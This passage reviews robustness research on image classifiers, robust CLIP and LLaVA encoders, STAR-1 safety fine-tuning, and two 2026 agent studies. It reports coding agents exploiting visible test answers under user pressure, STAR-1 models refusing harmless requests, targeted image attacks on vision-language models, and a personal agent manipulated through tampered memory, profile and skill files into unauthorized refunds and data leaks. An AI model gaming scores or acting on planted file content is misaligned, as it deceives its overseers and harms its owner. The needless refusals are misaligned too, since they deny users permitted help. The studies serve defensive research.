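| ResNet with depth-wise convolutions | 79.7% | 10.6% | 50.1% | 41.3% | 29.1% |
| + patches | 78.5% | 17.0% | 44.3% | 44.8% | 32.0% |
| + large filters | 79.0% | 18.8% | 42.5% | 45.2% | 32.4% |
| + fewer activation and normalization layers | 79.4% | 18.6% | 42.3% | 45.9% | 33.0% |
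| DeiT-S | 79.8% | 16.2% | 42.8% | 41.9% | 29.1% |

Patches account for roughly three quarters of the improvement but reduce clean accuracy somewhat, and the other two changes recover most of that loss. The order of the changes matters, though. In another of the four networks, removing layers alone raised ImageNet-R accuracy from 42.9% to 47.2%.

All four networks outperformed DeiT-S on all four shifted test sets, so attention is not necessary for this kind of robustness. This corrects the 2021 explanation, but most of the 2021 measurements still hold, and an ordinary ResNet does perform worse than a transformer on these images. Wang and colleagues did not test ImageNet-A, where DeiT-S had scored nearly twice as high as the best ResNet-50, and they ran no adversarial attacks.

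### Independent comparisons

Pinto, Torr and Dokania reached a similar conclusion about shifted data at about the same time in *An Impartial Take to the CNN vs Transformer Robustness Contest* (2022). They found that the newest convolutional networks, particularly ConvNeXt, which borrows much of its design from transformers, could match and sometimes beat the best transformers. They found that neither family was clearly better and that both had similar weaknesses, such as relying on textures and backgrounds.

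*Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* (Singh, Croce and Hein, 2023), from the University of Tübingen, provides the most informative comparison for adversarial attacks. It improves the design and the training of several networks separately. The improved training starts from a network already trained to classify clean images, adds heavy data augmentation and runs for 300 epochs instead of 50. The improved design replaces the first layer, which cuts the image into patches, with a convolutional stem, a few small overlapping convolutions.

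They trained every network at ε = 4 and tested it with AutoAttack under that limit and two others not used in training, ℓ2 and ℓ1. The ℓ2 limit caps the square root of the sum of the squared changes, and the ℓ1 limit caps the sum of the absolute changes. Both let an attacker change a few pixels a lot.

| Network | Basic training, ε = 4 | Improved training, ε = 4 | Improved training, ℓ2 | Improved training, ℓ1 |
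|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-T | 37.1% | 48.6% | 38.0% | 14.9% |
| ConvNeXt-T, convolutional stem | 37.6% | 49.5% | 48.4% | 24.5% |
| ViT-S (transformer) | 31.8% | 44.0% | 37.5% | 15.1% |
| ViT-S, convolutional stem | 34.4% | 48.1% | 50.4% | 26.7% |

Better training added 11 to 14 points against the attack that the networks had trained for, and the improved stem added 1 to 4. With both improvements, ConvNeXt and the transformer differed by little more than 1 point. Against the other two attacks, the stem alone added 10 to 13 points to the fully trained networks. How much the design matters therefore depends heavily on whether the attacker stays within the limit the defender expected.

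In the same study, Singh and colleagues retested the two adversarially trained models from 2021 that Bai and colleagues had found about equally robust. Their robust accuracy was again close at ε = 4, at 35.5% for ResNet-50 and 36.6% for the transformer, but the transformer was well ahead under the ℓ2 limit (41.4% to 18.2%) and the ℓ1 limit (21.8% to 3.9%). Among Singh and colleagues' own larger models, ConvNeXt was slightly ahead at ε = 4 and the transformer was well ahead under the other two limits. Like Bai and colleagues, they declared no clear winner.

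The Tübingen results conflict with those of Xie's group on two points. Bai and colleagues had found that heavy augmentation harmed ResNet-50's adversarial training, but in the Tübingen work it added 4.9 points to ConvNeXt-T when the network started from weights trained on clean images. Without that start, Singh's training with heavy augmentation also failed. The second point concerns the network's first layer. Wang and colleagues had found that convolutional stems gave 3 to 5 points more error on ImageNet-C than patches did. Patches seem to help with corrupted and stylized images, while convolutional stems seem to help against attacks, so a designer who wants both kinds of robustness has to compromise.

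### AdvXL

All these models were trained on ImageNet's 1.28 million training images, while the largest ordinary vision models used hundreds of millions or more. Adversarial training had stayed small because every attack step adds another pass through the network. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) reduced the computation required with AdvXL, a method that keeps computation light for most of the training and finishes with a short, compute-intensive stage.

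In the first stage, the network trains on images of 112 by 112 pixels, altered by one-step PGD. The second stage uses 224 by 224 pixels and three attack steps. The smaller images have a quarter as many patches, and using one attack step instead of three halves the number of passes through the network, so each image in the first stage needs about an eighth of the computation it would need in the second.

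Training ViT-B, a mid-sized transformer, on small images and then fine-tuning it gave 52.5% robust accuracy against 20-step PGD, slightly below the 54.5% from using full-size images throughout. Before fine-tuning, the network reached only 39.3%. Using three attack steps in the small-image stage was no better than using one. *Double Visual Defense* (2025) later used similar stages to train ΔCLIP, a robust model for matching images with text.

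Web images come with captions instead of class labels, so AdvXL borrows the text half of CLIP, a model that learns to match images with their captions. The text half stays fixed and turns each caption into a list of numbers, h^T. The image network learns to produce a matching list, h^I, for the right picture. For image i, half of the loss is

$$-\log \frac{\exp(h^I_i \cdot h^T_i / \tau)}{\sum_j \exp(h^I_i \cdot h^T_j / \tau)}$$

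where j runs over all the captions in the batch and τ is a learned scaling factor. The loss is small when the image matches its own caption much better than the others. The other half does the same from caption to image. Adversarial training then proceeds as usual with this loss.

The table shows the results as the models and datasets grew. ImageNet-21K has about 13 million images, LAION-400M has 400 million, and DataComp-1B has about 1.3 billion. ViT-L and ViT-H are larger versions of ViT-B.

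| Model | Data added to ImageNet | Images processed in the cheap stage | Computation (10¹⁹ operations) | Clean | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | none | 256 million | 0.5 | 73.0% | 52.5% |
| ViT-L | none | 256 million | 1.7 | 74.8% | 54.7% |
| ViT-H | none | 256 million | 5.7 | 76.5% | 54.9% |
| ViT-L | ImageNet-21K | 256 million | 1.7 | 75.8% | 56.1% |
| ViT-L | ImageNet-21K | 789 million | 3.4 | 77.2% | 58.3% |
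| ViT-H | ImageNet-21K | 789 million | 8.1 | 79.0% | 60.5% |
| ViT-L | LAION-400M | 2.56 billion | 8.8 | 80.5% | 62.2% |
| ViT-H | DataComp-1B | 5.12 billion | 38.6 | 83.3% | 68.2% |

With training on ImageNet alone, moving from ViT-L to ViT-H more than tripled the computation and gained 0.2 points. The same move gained 2.2 points when ImageNet-21K was added. More varied data helped even when the number of images processed stayed the same, adding 1.4 points for ViT-L. In the last row, the model, the data and the length of training all change, so the large gain can't be attributed to any one of them.

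The largest model, ViT-g, has about a billion parameters. After a further short training stage at 336 by 336 pixels, it reached 83.9% accuracy on clean images and 71.0% under AutoAttack at ε = 4, which lets the attacker change each colour value by up to 4 steps. The previous best under this attack was 59.6%, from a network with a fifth as many parameters that had trained only on ImageNet, with about a twelfth of the computation. ViT-g also reached 70.4% under the ℓ2 limit and 46.7% under the ℓ1 limit, about 13 to 14 points above earlier models, although its training included neither.

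Scale also changed which design did better. With ImageNet alone, ConvNeXt-B beat ViT-B by 54.2% to 52.5%. With LAION-400M, ViT-L beat ConvNeXt-L by 62.2% to 58.5%. There is only one comparison at each size, and the recipe was designed mainly for transformers, but the results fit the other evidence that neither design is better at every scale.

### The ImageNet record

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks defences by their accuracy under AutoAttack. Its ImageNet test uses 5,000 fixed images at ε = 4, and AdvXL's 71.0% comes from the same procedure. In June 2024, five months after AdvXL appeared, the MeanSparse method raised the leaderboard's top ImageNet score from 59.56% to 59.64%. AdvXL's models were apparently not listed, so the top score was more than 11 points below the best published result.

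The new record came from classifying just four more images correctly out of 5,000. MeanSparse adds an operator to a finished network that suppresses small variations in its features, and on CIFAR-10 this made AutoAttack somewhat less effective. RobustBench lists a MeanSparse model with 75.28% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, but 73.10% under an attack adapted to the operator. AutoAttack is a good standard test, but it does not replace the adaptive attacks that Athalye and colleagues called for in 2018.

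In 2025, Wu, Song and colleagues noted in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* that transformers led RobustBench's ImageNet table, which they attributed to ample data, while convolutional networks led its tables for the much smaller CIFAR datasets. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) still used several of AdvXL's models as robust image encoders, testing them inside models that answer questions about pictures.

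## Safety of vision-language models, reasoning models and agents, 2023 to 2026

Vision-language models take images and text and answer in text. Most combine an image encoder with a language model. LLaVA, an open model used in much of this research, takes its encoder from CLIP. The encoder turns an image into lists of numbers, which the language model processes along with the user's question, so an attacker who distorts the encoder's output can change the model's answer.

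### The unicorn benchmark

Xie's group first tested vision-language models broadly in 2023. Tu, Cui and colleagues (2023) compared 20 open models and OpenAI's GPT-4V in *How Many Unicorns Are in This Image?*, using unusual inputs and inputs made to mislead the models. One test had 4,244 questions about whether an object was present, or how many there were, in photographs with odd poses, textures, weather or surroundings. A second version made the questions hypothetical, such as how many cars there would be if someone added two.

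All the open models except four early ones (the MiniGPT4 family) scored above 95% when asked whether an object was present. Tu and colleagues concluded that the models handled unusual images well. But the correct answer to all these questions was yes, so a model that always said yes would have scored 100%. PandaGPT and Fuyu seem to have said yes almost every time. PandaGPT scored 100% on the plain questions but about 2% when a hypothetical made the correct answer no, and Fuyu scored similarly.

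Counting questions were a better test. The best open model, Qwen-VL-Chat, counted correctly 65.6% of the time on plain questions and 34.4% when the question included a hypothetical. Across all question types, the hypotheticals lowered accuracy by 17.1 points on average. GPT-4V's accuracy fell from 80.6% to 69.0%, but its scores are not comparable with the rest because it answered only 100 questions per test, chosen because four other models had all got them wrong. The models, including GPT-4V, also struggled with simple line drawings.

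To test misleading inputs, Tu and colleagues altered images to make models describe things that were not there. Images altered to fool only CLIP's encoder also misled many of the open models. GPT-4V was more resistant, partly because it could decline to answer. Altered images were less reliable at getting models to follow harmful instructions. The team also found that teaching a language model to handle images usually weakened its existing safety training.

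### Making CLIP robust

Since the encoder was such a weak point, several groups tried to make CLIP itself robust. Adversarial training from scratch would have been very expensive, so they took the finished CLIP and briefly fine-tuned it on ImageNet. Nguyen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Adversarially Robust Model Experts in Vision-Language Models*, explain how the two best-known methods differ. TeCoA uses class labels: it trains the encoder to match an attacked image with the name of the right class. FARE uses no labels, and instead keeps the encoder's output for an attacked image close to the original CLIP's output for the clean one:

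$$\min_\theta \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \big\| f_\theta(x+\delta) - f_{\text{CLIP}}(x) \big\|_2^2$$

Here f_θ is the encoder being trained and f_CLIP is the original encoder. TeCoA tends to do better on classes it has trained on, while FARE's robustness transfers better to new data.

*Double Visual Defense*, by Zeyu Wang, Xie and two researchers at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, instead uses adversarial training from the start and at both stages of building a vision-language model. The first stage produces ΔCLIP:

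$$\min_{\theta_I} \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L_{\text{con}}(x+\delta,\, y)$$

L_con is the loss for matching images with captions, as in AdvXL; y stands for the captions and θ_I for the image encoder's weights. The attack alters each image to make it match the wrong caption, and the image encoder is trained to match the altered image to the right one. The text encoder is trained beforehand on clean data and then kept fixed. AdvXL's main models finished with training on ImageNet's classes, but ΔCLIP uses only captions, half of them machine-generated. Its training processed about 5.8 billion images in three stages, with image size increasing from 112 to 336 pixels a side and the number of attack steps from two to four.

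The second stage applies the same idea to LLaVA's instruction tuning, in which the model learns to answer questions about images one word at a time:

$$\min_\phi \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \; -\sum_t \log p_\phi\big(y_t \mid f(x+\delta),\, y_{<t}\big)$$

Here y_t is the next word of the correct answer, y_<t the words before it, and φ the model's weights. Suppose the correct answer for a photograph of a dog begins "A dog". On the clean image, the model might give "dog" a probability of 0.8 after "A", for a loss of 0.22. If the attack lowers the probability to 0.1, the loss rises to 2.3, and training adjusts the weights to raise the probability again. The team calls the result Δ²LLaVA. A version called ΔLLaVA uses ΔCLIP with ordinary instruction tuning, which lets the team measure each stage separately.

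### Results for ΔCLIP

In the first tests, which were zero-shot, the model classified each image by comparing it with the names of the possible classes. The team ran the two PGD attacks from AutoAttack on 1,000 images from each data set, with a budget of 4/255 (also written as ε = 4). Stanford Cars contains car photographs sorted by make and model.

| Model | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, attacked | Cars, clean | Cars, attacked |
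|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CLIP | 76.6% | 0% | 79.4% | 0% |
| CLIP with TeCoA | 74.9% | 42.5% | 37.8% | 8.5% |
| CLIP with FARE | 70.8% | 35.4% | 63.8% | 12.7% |
| ΔCLIP | 74.8% | 60.0% | 91.7% | 88.0% |

The gain on ImageNet is notable because TeCoA and FARE had trained on that data set. The difference on cars is very large. The team suspects that brief fine-tuning made those models overfit to ImageNet. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026) similarly argues that fine-tuning CLIP on a classification data set reduces its abilities and limits how far its robustness transfers.

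ΔCLIP did worse than other models on some datasets. On EuroSAT, a set of satellite images, its accuracy under attack was 5.0%, compared with 11.1% for FARE. On ImageNet-A, a set of difficult photographs, its accuracy without an attack was 46.1%, compared with 77.5% for ordinary CLIP.

### Results for LLaVA

The next table gives results for captioning and question answering. Captioning scores use CIDEr, which measures how closely a caption matches human-written captions and can exceed 100. The percentages are accuracy on VQAv2, a standard set of questions about images. The team attacked 500 images or questions per data set.

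| Model | Captions, clean | Captions, 4/255 | Captions, 8/255 | Questions, clean | Questions, 4/255 | Questions, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA with ordinary CLIP | 121.7 | 4.4 | 2.6 | 71.5% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| LLaVA with TeCoA | 94.0 | 41.1 | 25.0 | 61.8% | 31.3% | 22.4% |
| LLaVA with FARE | 106.8 | 52.8 | 30.4 | 66.4% | 30.5% | 20.7% |
| ΔLLaVA | 120.1 | 100.1 | 76.4 | 74.8% | 59.6% | 41.1% |
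| Δ²LLaVA, trained at 4/255 | 116.6 | 104.4 | 79.8 | 73.8% | 64.9% | 43.9% |
| Δ²LLaVA, trained at 8/255 | 108.6 | 95.4 | 81.3 | 69.5% | 61.0% | 52.4% |

Most of the improvement came from the robust encoder. Adversarial instruction tuning usually added a few points, but added 11.3 points on questions at the larger budget. It also lowered clean scores, particularly in the version trained at 8/255. When the team tried this tuning with ordinary CLIP, the model collapsed.

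Another test used targeted attacks, which try to make the model output a chosen sentence, such as a warning to sell stocks. At 4/255, the attacks always succeeded against LLaVA with ordinary CLIP and never against the robust models. At 16/255, they succeeded 65.0% of the time against FARE, 26.7% against TeCoA, 20.0% against the Δ²LLaVA trained at 4/255 and 3.3% against the one trained at 8/255. There were only 60 attempts per model, so 3.3% means two successes.

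The success rate alone also overstates the robustness of a model that ignores the image, because any answer other than the target sentence counts as a successful defence. The team therefore scored the captions too. Under the 4/255 attack, TeCoA's captions scored 65.2 on average and those of the Δ²LLaVA trained at 8/255 scored 107.8. At 16/255, some of the altered images aimed at Δ²LLaVA seemed to contain parts of the target sentence, which a person might notice.

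### How much is due to the method

ΔCLIP differs from its rivals in more than its training method. It uses ViT-H, a larger network than their ViT-L, and takes images of 336 by 336 pixels rather than 224 by 224. FARE was trained for only two passes over ImageNet, or about 2.6 million attacked images, while ΔCLIP was trained on more than 2,000 times as many. *Double Visual Defense* has no comparison at equal size, so its results can't show how much each difference contributed.

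Malik, Shamshad and colleagues in Abu Dhabi later tested closely related encoders in *Robust-LLaVA* (2025). They put AdvXL's two largest encoders into LLaVA and trained the language part to work with them. Under attack at 4/255, the larger encoder scored 76.6 on captioning, compared with 35.1 for FARE, but here too the new encoders were much bigger than FARE's.

The follow-up, *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, separates the effect of encoder size from that of training. It includes a ViT-L encoder trained with only the image-caption stage of AdvXL, and a version of FARE retrained at the higher image resolution. The table gives averages over two captioning and four question-answering data sets under the strongest attack, with perturbations of up to 8/255.

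| Encoder in LLaVA | Network | Captions | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CLIP | ViT-L | 1.1 | 0% |
| FARE | ViT-L | 13.0 | 14.2% |
| AdvXL, image-caption stage only | ViT-L | 41.6 | 25.9% |
| AdvXL, with ImageNet stage | ViT-g | 34.4 | 22.4% |

At equal size, large-scale adversarial training produced a captioning score more than three times FARE's. Moving from ViT-L to ViT-H with the same training method raised the score only from 41.6 to 44.2, so size probably explains little of ΔCLIP's advantage. The rest could come from the amount of adversarial training, the variety of the data or the use of captions, but this comparison doesn't separate them. The ImageNet stage seems to hurt performance, since the much larger ViT-g did worse after it.

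The same study supports the second stage of Double Visual Defense. Adversarial instruction tuning raised the ViT-L encoder's scores from 41.6 to 43.5 on captioning and from 25.9% to 30.2% on question answering, and it failed with ordinary CLIP, as Xie's group had found. But it worked best when the encoder's weights stayed fixed. Letting them change lowered the captioning score from 43.5 to 35.1. Δ²LLaVA lets them change, though at a twentieth of the normal rate, so it may lose some robustness.

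The study also tried adding random noise to the image before an ordinary LLaVA model processes it, a method similar to Xie's first defence, from 2017. The noise raised the model's scores under attack close to those of robust models. This was true even when the attack averaged over many random draws, the technique that had broken the 2017 defence. But the noise failed against attackers with full knowledge who adapted to it, so the researchers recommend it only when the attacker doesn't know about it.

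### Rival defences and remaining gaps

Fine-tuning needs far less computation than large-scale training, and other groups continue to improve it. Nguyen and colleagues train a TeCoA-style and a FARE-style encoder side by side, let each learn from the other and merge them. The merged encoder beats either alone. *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model* (2026) reports a method that scores 1.8 points higher than FARE on captioning at 8/255 and 1.4 points higher on question answering. These gains are small compared with those from large-scale training, although the tests differ. Some defences don't retrain the encoder. *Adversarial Defense in Vision-Language Models* (2026), an overview, lists methods that adjust the text prompt or clean up the encoder's output when the model is in use.

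Robustness to attack still doesn't guarantee robustness to ordinary variation. *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (2026) tested classification, segmentation and question answering on naturally difficult images and found that robust CLIP did worse than ordinary CLIP in most cases. On unattacked images, ΔCLIP scored higher than ordinary CLIP on drawings (68.3% to 61.0% on ImageNet-Sketch) but lower on ObjectNet, a set of everyday objects in unusual positions (63.3% to 71.7%).

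Double Visual Defense also covers only images, and ΔCLIP's text encoder has had no adversarial training. *Robustness in Both Domains* (2025) argues that CLIP needs a robust text encoder too.

### STAR-1

In 2025 Xie's group also began working on reasoning models, such as DeepSeek-R1, which write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. DeepSeek has also released smaller models trained to imitate R1, and these often comply with harmful requests. In tests, one with 7 billion parameters gave safe answers 45.4% of the time, while a comparable ordinary chat model did so 80.7% of the time.

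Wang, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *STAR-1*, tried to correct this with only 1,000 training examples, which they selected in several steps:

1. They collected 529,816 harmful requests from 18 sources and removed duplicates, leaving 40,961.
2. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, sorted the requests into eight categories, such as privacy and self-harm. The team wrote a safety policy for each.
3. DeepSeek-R1 received each request with the relevant policy and wrote out its reasoning and an answer.
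4. GPT-4o scored the results for safety, use of the right policy and sound reasoning. Only 2,368 got full marks on all three.
5. The team removed examples from over-represented sources and categories until 1,000 remained.

They then fine-tuned five of the smaller models on these examples. Fine-tuning the model with 8 billion parameters took 45 minutes on eight GPUs. Safety here is the average share of safe answers on four benchmarks, and reasoning is the average accuracy on five tests of mathematics, coding and knowledge.

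| Model size | Safety before | Safety after | Reasoning before | Reasoning after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 35.8% | 90.3% | 44.2% | 43.0% |
| 7 billion | 45.4% | 93.3% | 60.4% | 57.4% |
| 8 billion | 55.7% | 94.6% | 56.3% | 55.2% |
| 14 billion | 64.5% | 95.6% | 70.2% | 68.8% |
| 32 billion | 68.4% | 96.1% | 74.8% | 76.1% |

On average, safety rose by 40.0 points and reasoning fell by 1.1. The reasoning figure is rough because a mathematics test with 30 problems counts as much as a knowledge test with 12,102 questions. One more correct answer on the mathematics test would raise the average by 0.7 points.

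The quality of the training examples mattered more than their number. The 7-billion-parameter model reached 83.9% safety when trained on 1,000 examples that GPT-4o had scored lower, compared with 70.6% when trained on all 40,000 examples of SafeChain, an earlier data set. Removing the written reasoning from the examples lowered the safety of the three smallest reasoning models by 18.5 points on average, but ordinary chat models did better without it.

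The method relies heavily on GPT-4o to judge what a good answer is. A different model, Meta's Llama Guard, scored the safety results, which avoids the most obvious circularity, but any problems that both models miss would go unnoticed. The benchmarks are also a much easier test than the vision experiments, because they consist of 1,033 fixed requests rather than attacks built against the model being tested.

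A model can also score well on safety by refusing too much. On harmless questions that sound dangerous, two of the fine-tuned models avoided needless refusals just 68.9% of the time. Adding as many as 915 harmless requests that resembled the training requests raised this to 78.1%, but the share of safe answers to harmful requests fell from 94.0% to 90.3%.

### Coding agents under pressure

Two studies from April 2026 examine agents, which take actions such as editing files or sending email. The first, *Chasing the Public Score* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2026), involves no attacker. Coding agents had to build machine-learning models while a simulated user kept demanding a higher score. The agent's workspace contained the answers to the test behind that score, so the agent could raise the score by copying them or training on them. A second, hidden test showed whether the model had really improved.

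Their benchmark, AgentPressureBench, has 34 tasks from the competition site Kaggle. Thirteen agents attempted each task three times, with up to 30 rounds per attempt. Agents exploited the visible answers in 403 of the 1,326 runs, and at least once on every task. Only Llama 3.3 70B never exploited them. OpenAI's GPT models did so in 61.0% of runs and Anthropic's Claude models in 27.3%. GPT-5.4 also judged which runs were exploitative. It agreed with human reviewers on 92.1% of a sample, and most of its errors were missed cases, so the true number is probably somewhat higher.

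Stronger agents exploited the answers more often. The rank correlation between an agent's exploitation rate and its results on the hidden tests was 0.77 after five rounds and 0.72 after all 30. The comparison covers 13 agents from four families, and the correlation partly reflects a gap between the GPT and Claude models and the weaker ones. The pattern is less clear among the agents that exploited the answers most. GPT-5.4 did so in 97.1% of runs but ranked only in the middle on the hidden tests, partly because it often stopped once it had a perfect visible score.

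The team then varied the wording of the instructions, testing each version in 12 runs (four agents on three tasks). With the default instructions, all 12 runs exploited the answers. A reminder to treat the answers as a held-out test reduced this to nine, and an explicit ban on using them for training, tuning or prediction reduced it to one. In one run with the reminder, Claude Opus 4.6 decided not to train on the answers but then copied them into its submission, which scored 1.00 on the visible test and 0.01 on the hidden one.

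Pressure mostly affected when the agents first exploited the shortcut. On average, this happened in round 20 with mild encouragement and round 4 with insistent demands. With abusive messages it happened in round 12, but the hidden results were the worst. Twelve runs is a small sample, but the effect of the explicit ban is large enough to be convincing. It suggests that these agents usually obey a ban when given one, though the user has to foresee the shortcut to ban it.

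### Tampering with a personal agent

OpenClaw is a personal agent with more than 220,000 installations that can manage its owner's email, payments and files. It keeps its memory, its profile of the owner and its skills (add-on instructions and programs) in files that it loads in every session and can edit. In *Your Agent, Their Asset*, Wang, Tu and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when someone tampers with those files. They attacked a working installation with test accounts, aiming for 12 harmful outcomes, such as issuing unauthorized refunds or sending a passport scan to a stranger. The table shows how often the agent carried out the harmful action without first asking for confirmation.

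| Files tampered with | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.0% | 25.0% | 36.7% | 26.7% | 24.6% |
| Memory | 44.2% | 80.8% | 83.3% | 89.2% | 74.4% |
| Profile | 33.1% | 63.1% | 75.4% | 85.4% | 64.3% |
| Skills | 55.4% | 57.7% | 71.5% | 88.5% | 68.3% |

Wang and colleagues conclude that the weakness lies in the agent's design rather than in any one model. Every model became much less safe, but the choice of model also mattered. With a tampered memory, Sonnet 4.5 carried out twice as many harmful actions as Opus 4.6.

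The best of three added defences was a checklist that the agent goes through before acting. With Sonnet 4.5, it cut the rate of harmful actions to 17.5% after tampering with the memory and 9.2% with the profile, but only to 63.8% with skills. A skill can include a program that runs without the model reading it, so a safer model or a better checklist can't fully prevent attacks through skills. The team suggests conventional security measures such as signed code and isolated execution.

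They also told the agent to protect its memory and profile files and to wait for the owner's approval before changing them. This cut the success rate of malicious edits from 87.0% to 5.0% on average. But legitimate updates, such as noting a new contact, fell from 100% to between 0.5% and 13.2%, depending on the model. Some of those would presumably go through once the owner approved them, but the agent would lose the automatic learning that makes it useful. The study covers one agent and hand-written attacks, so the exact rates may not apply to other systems.
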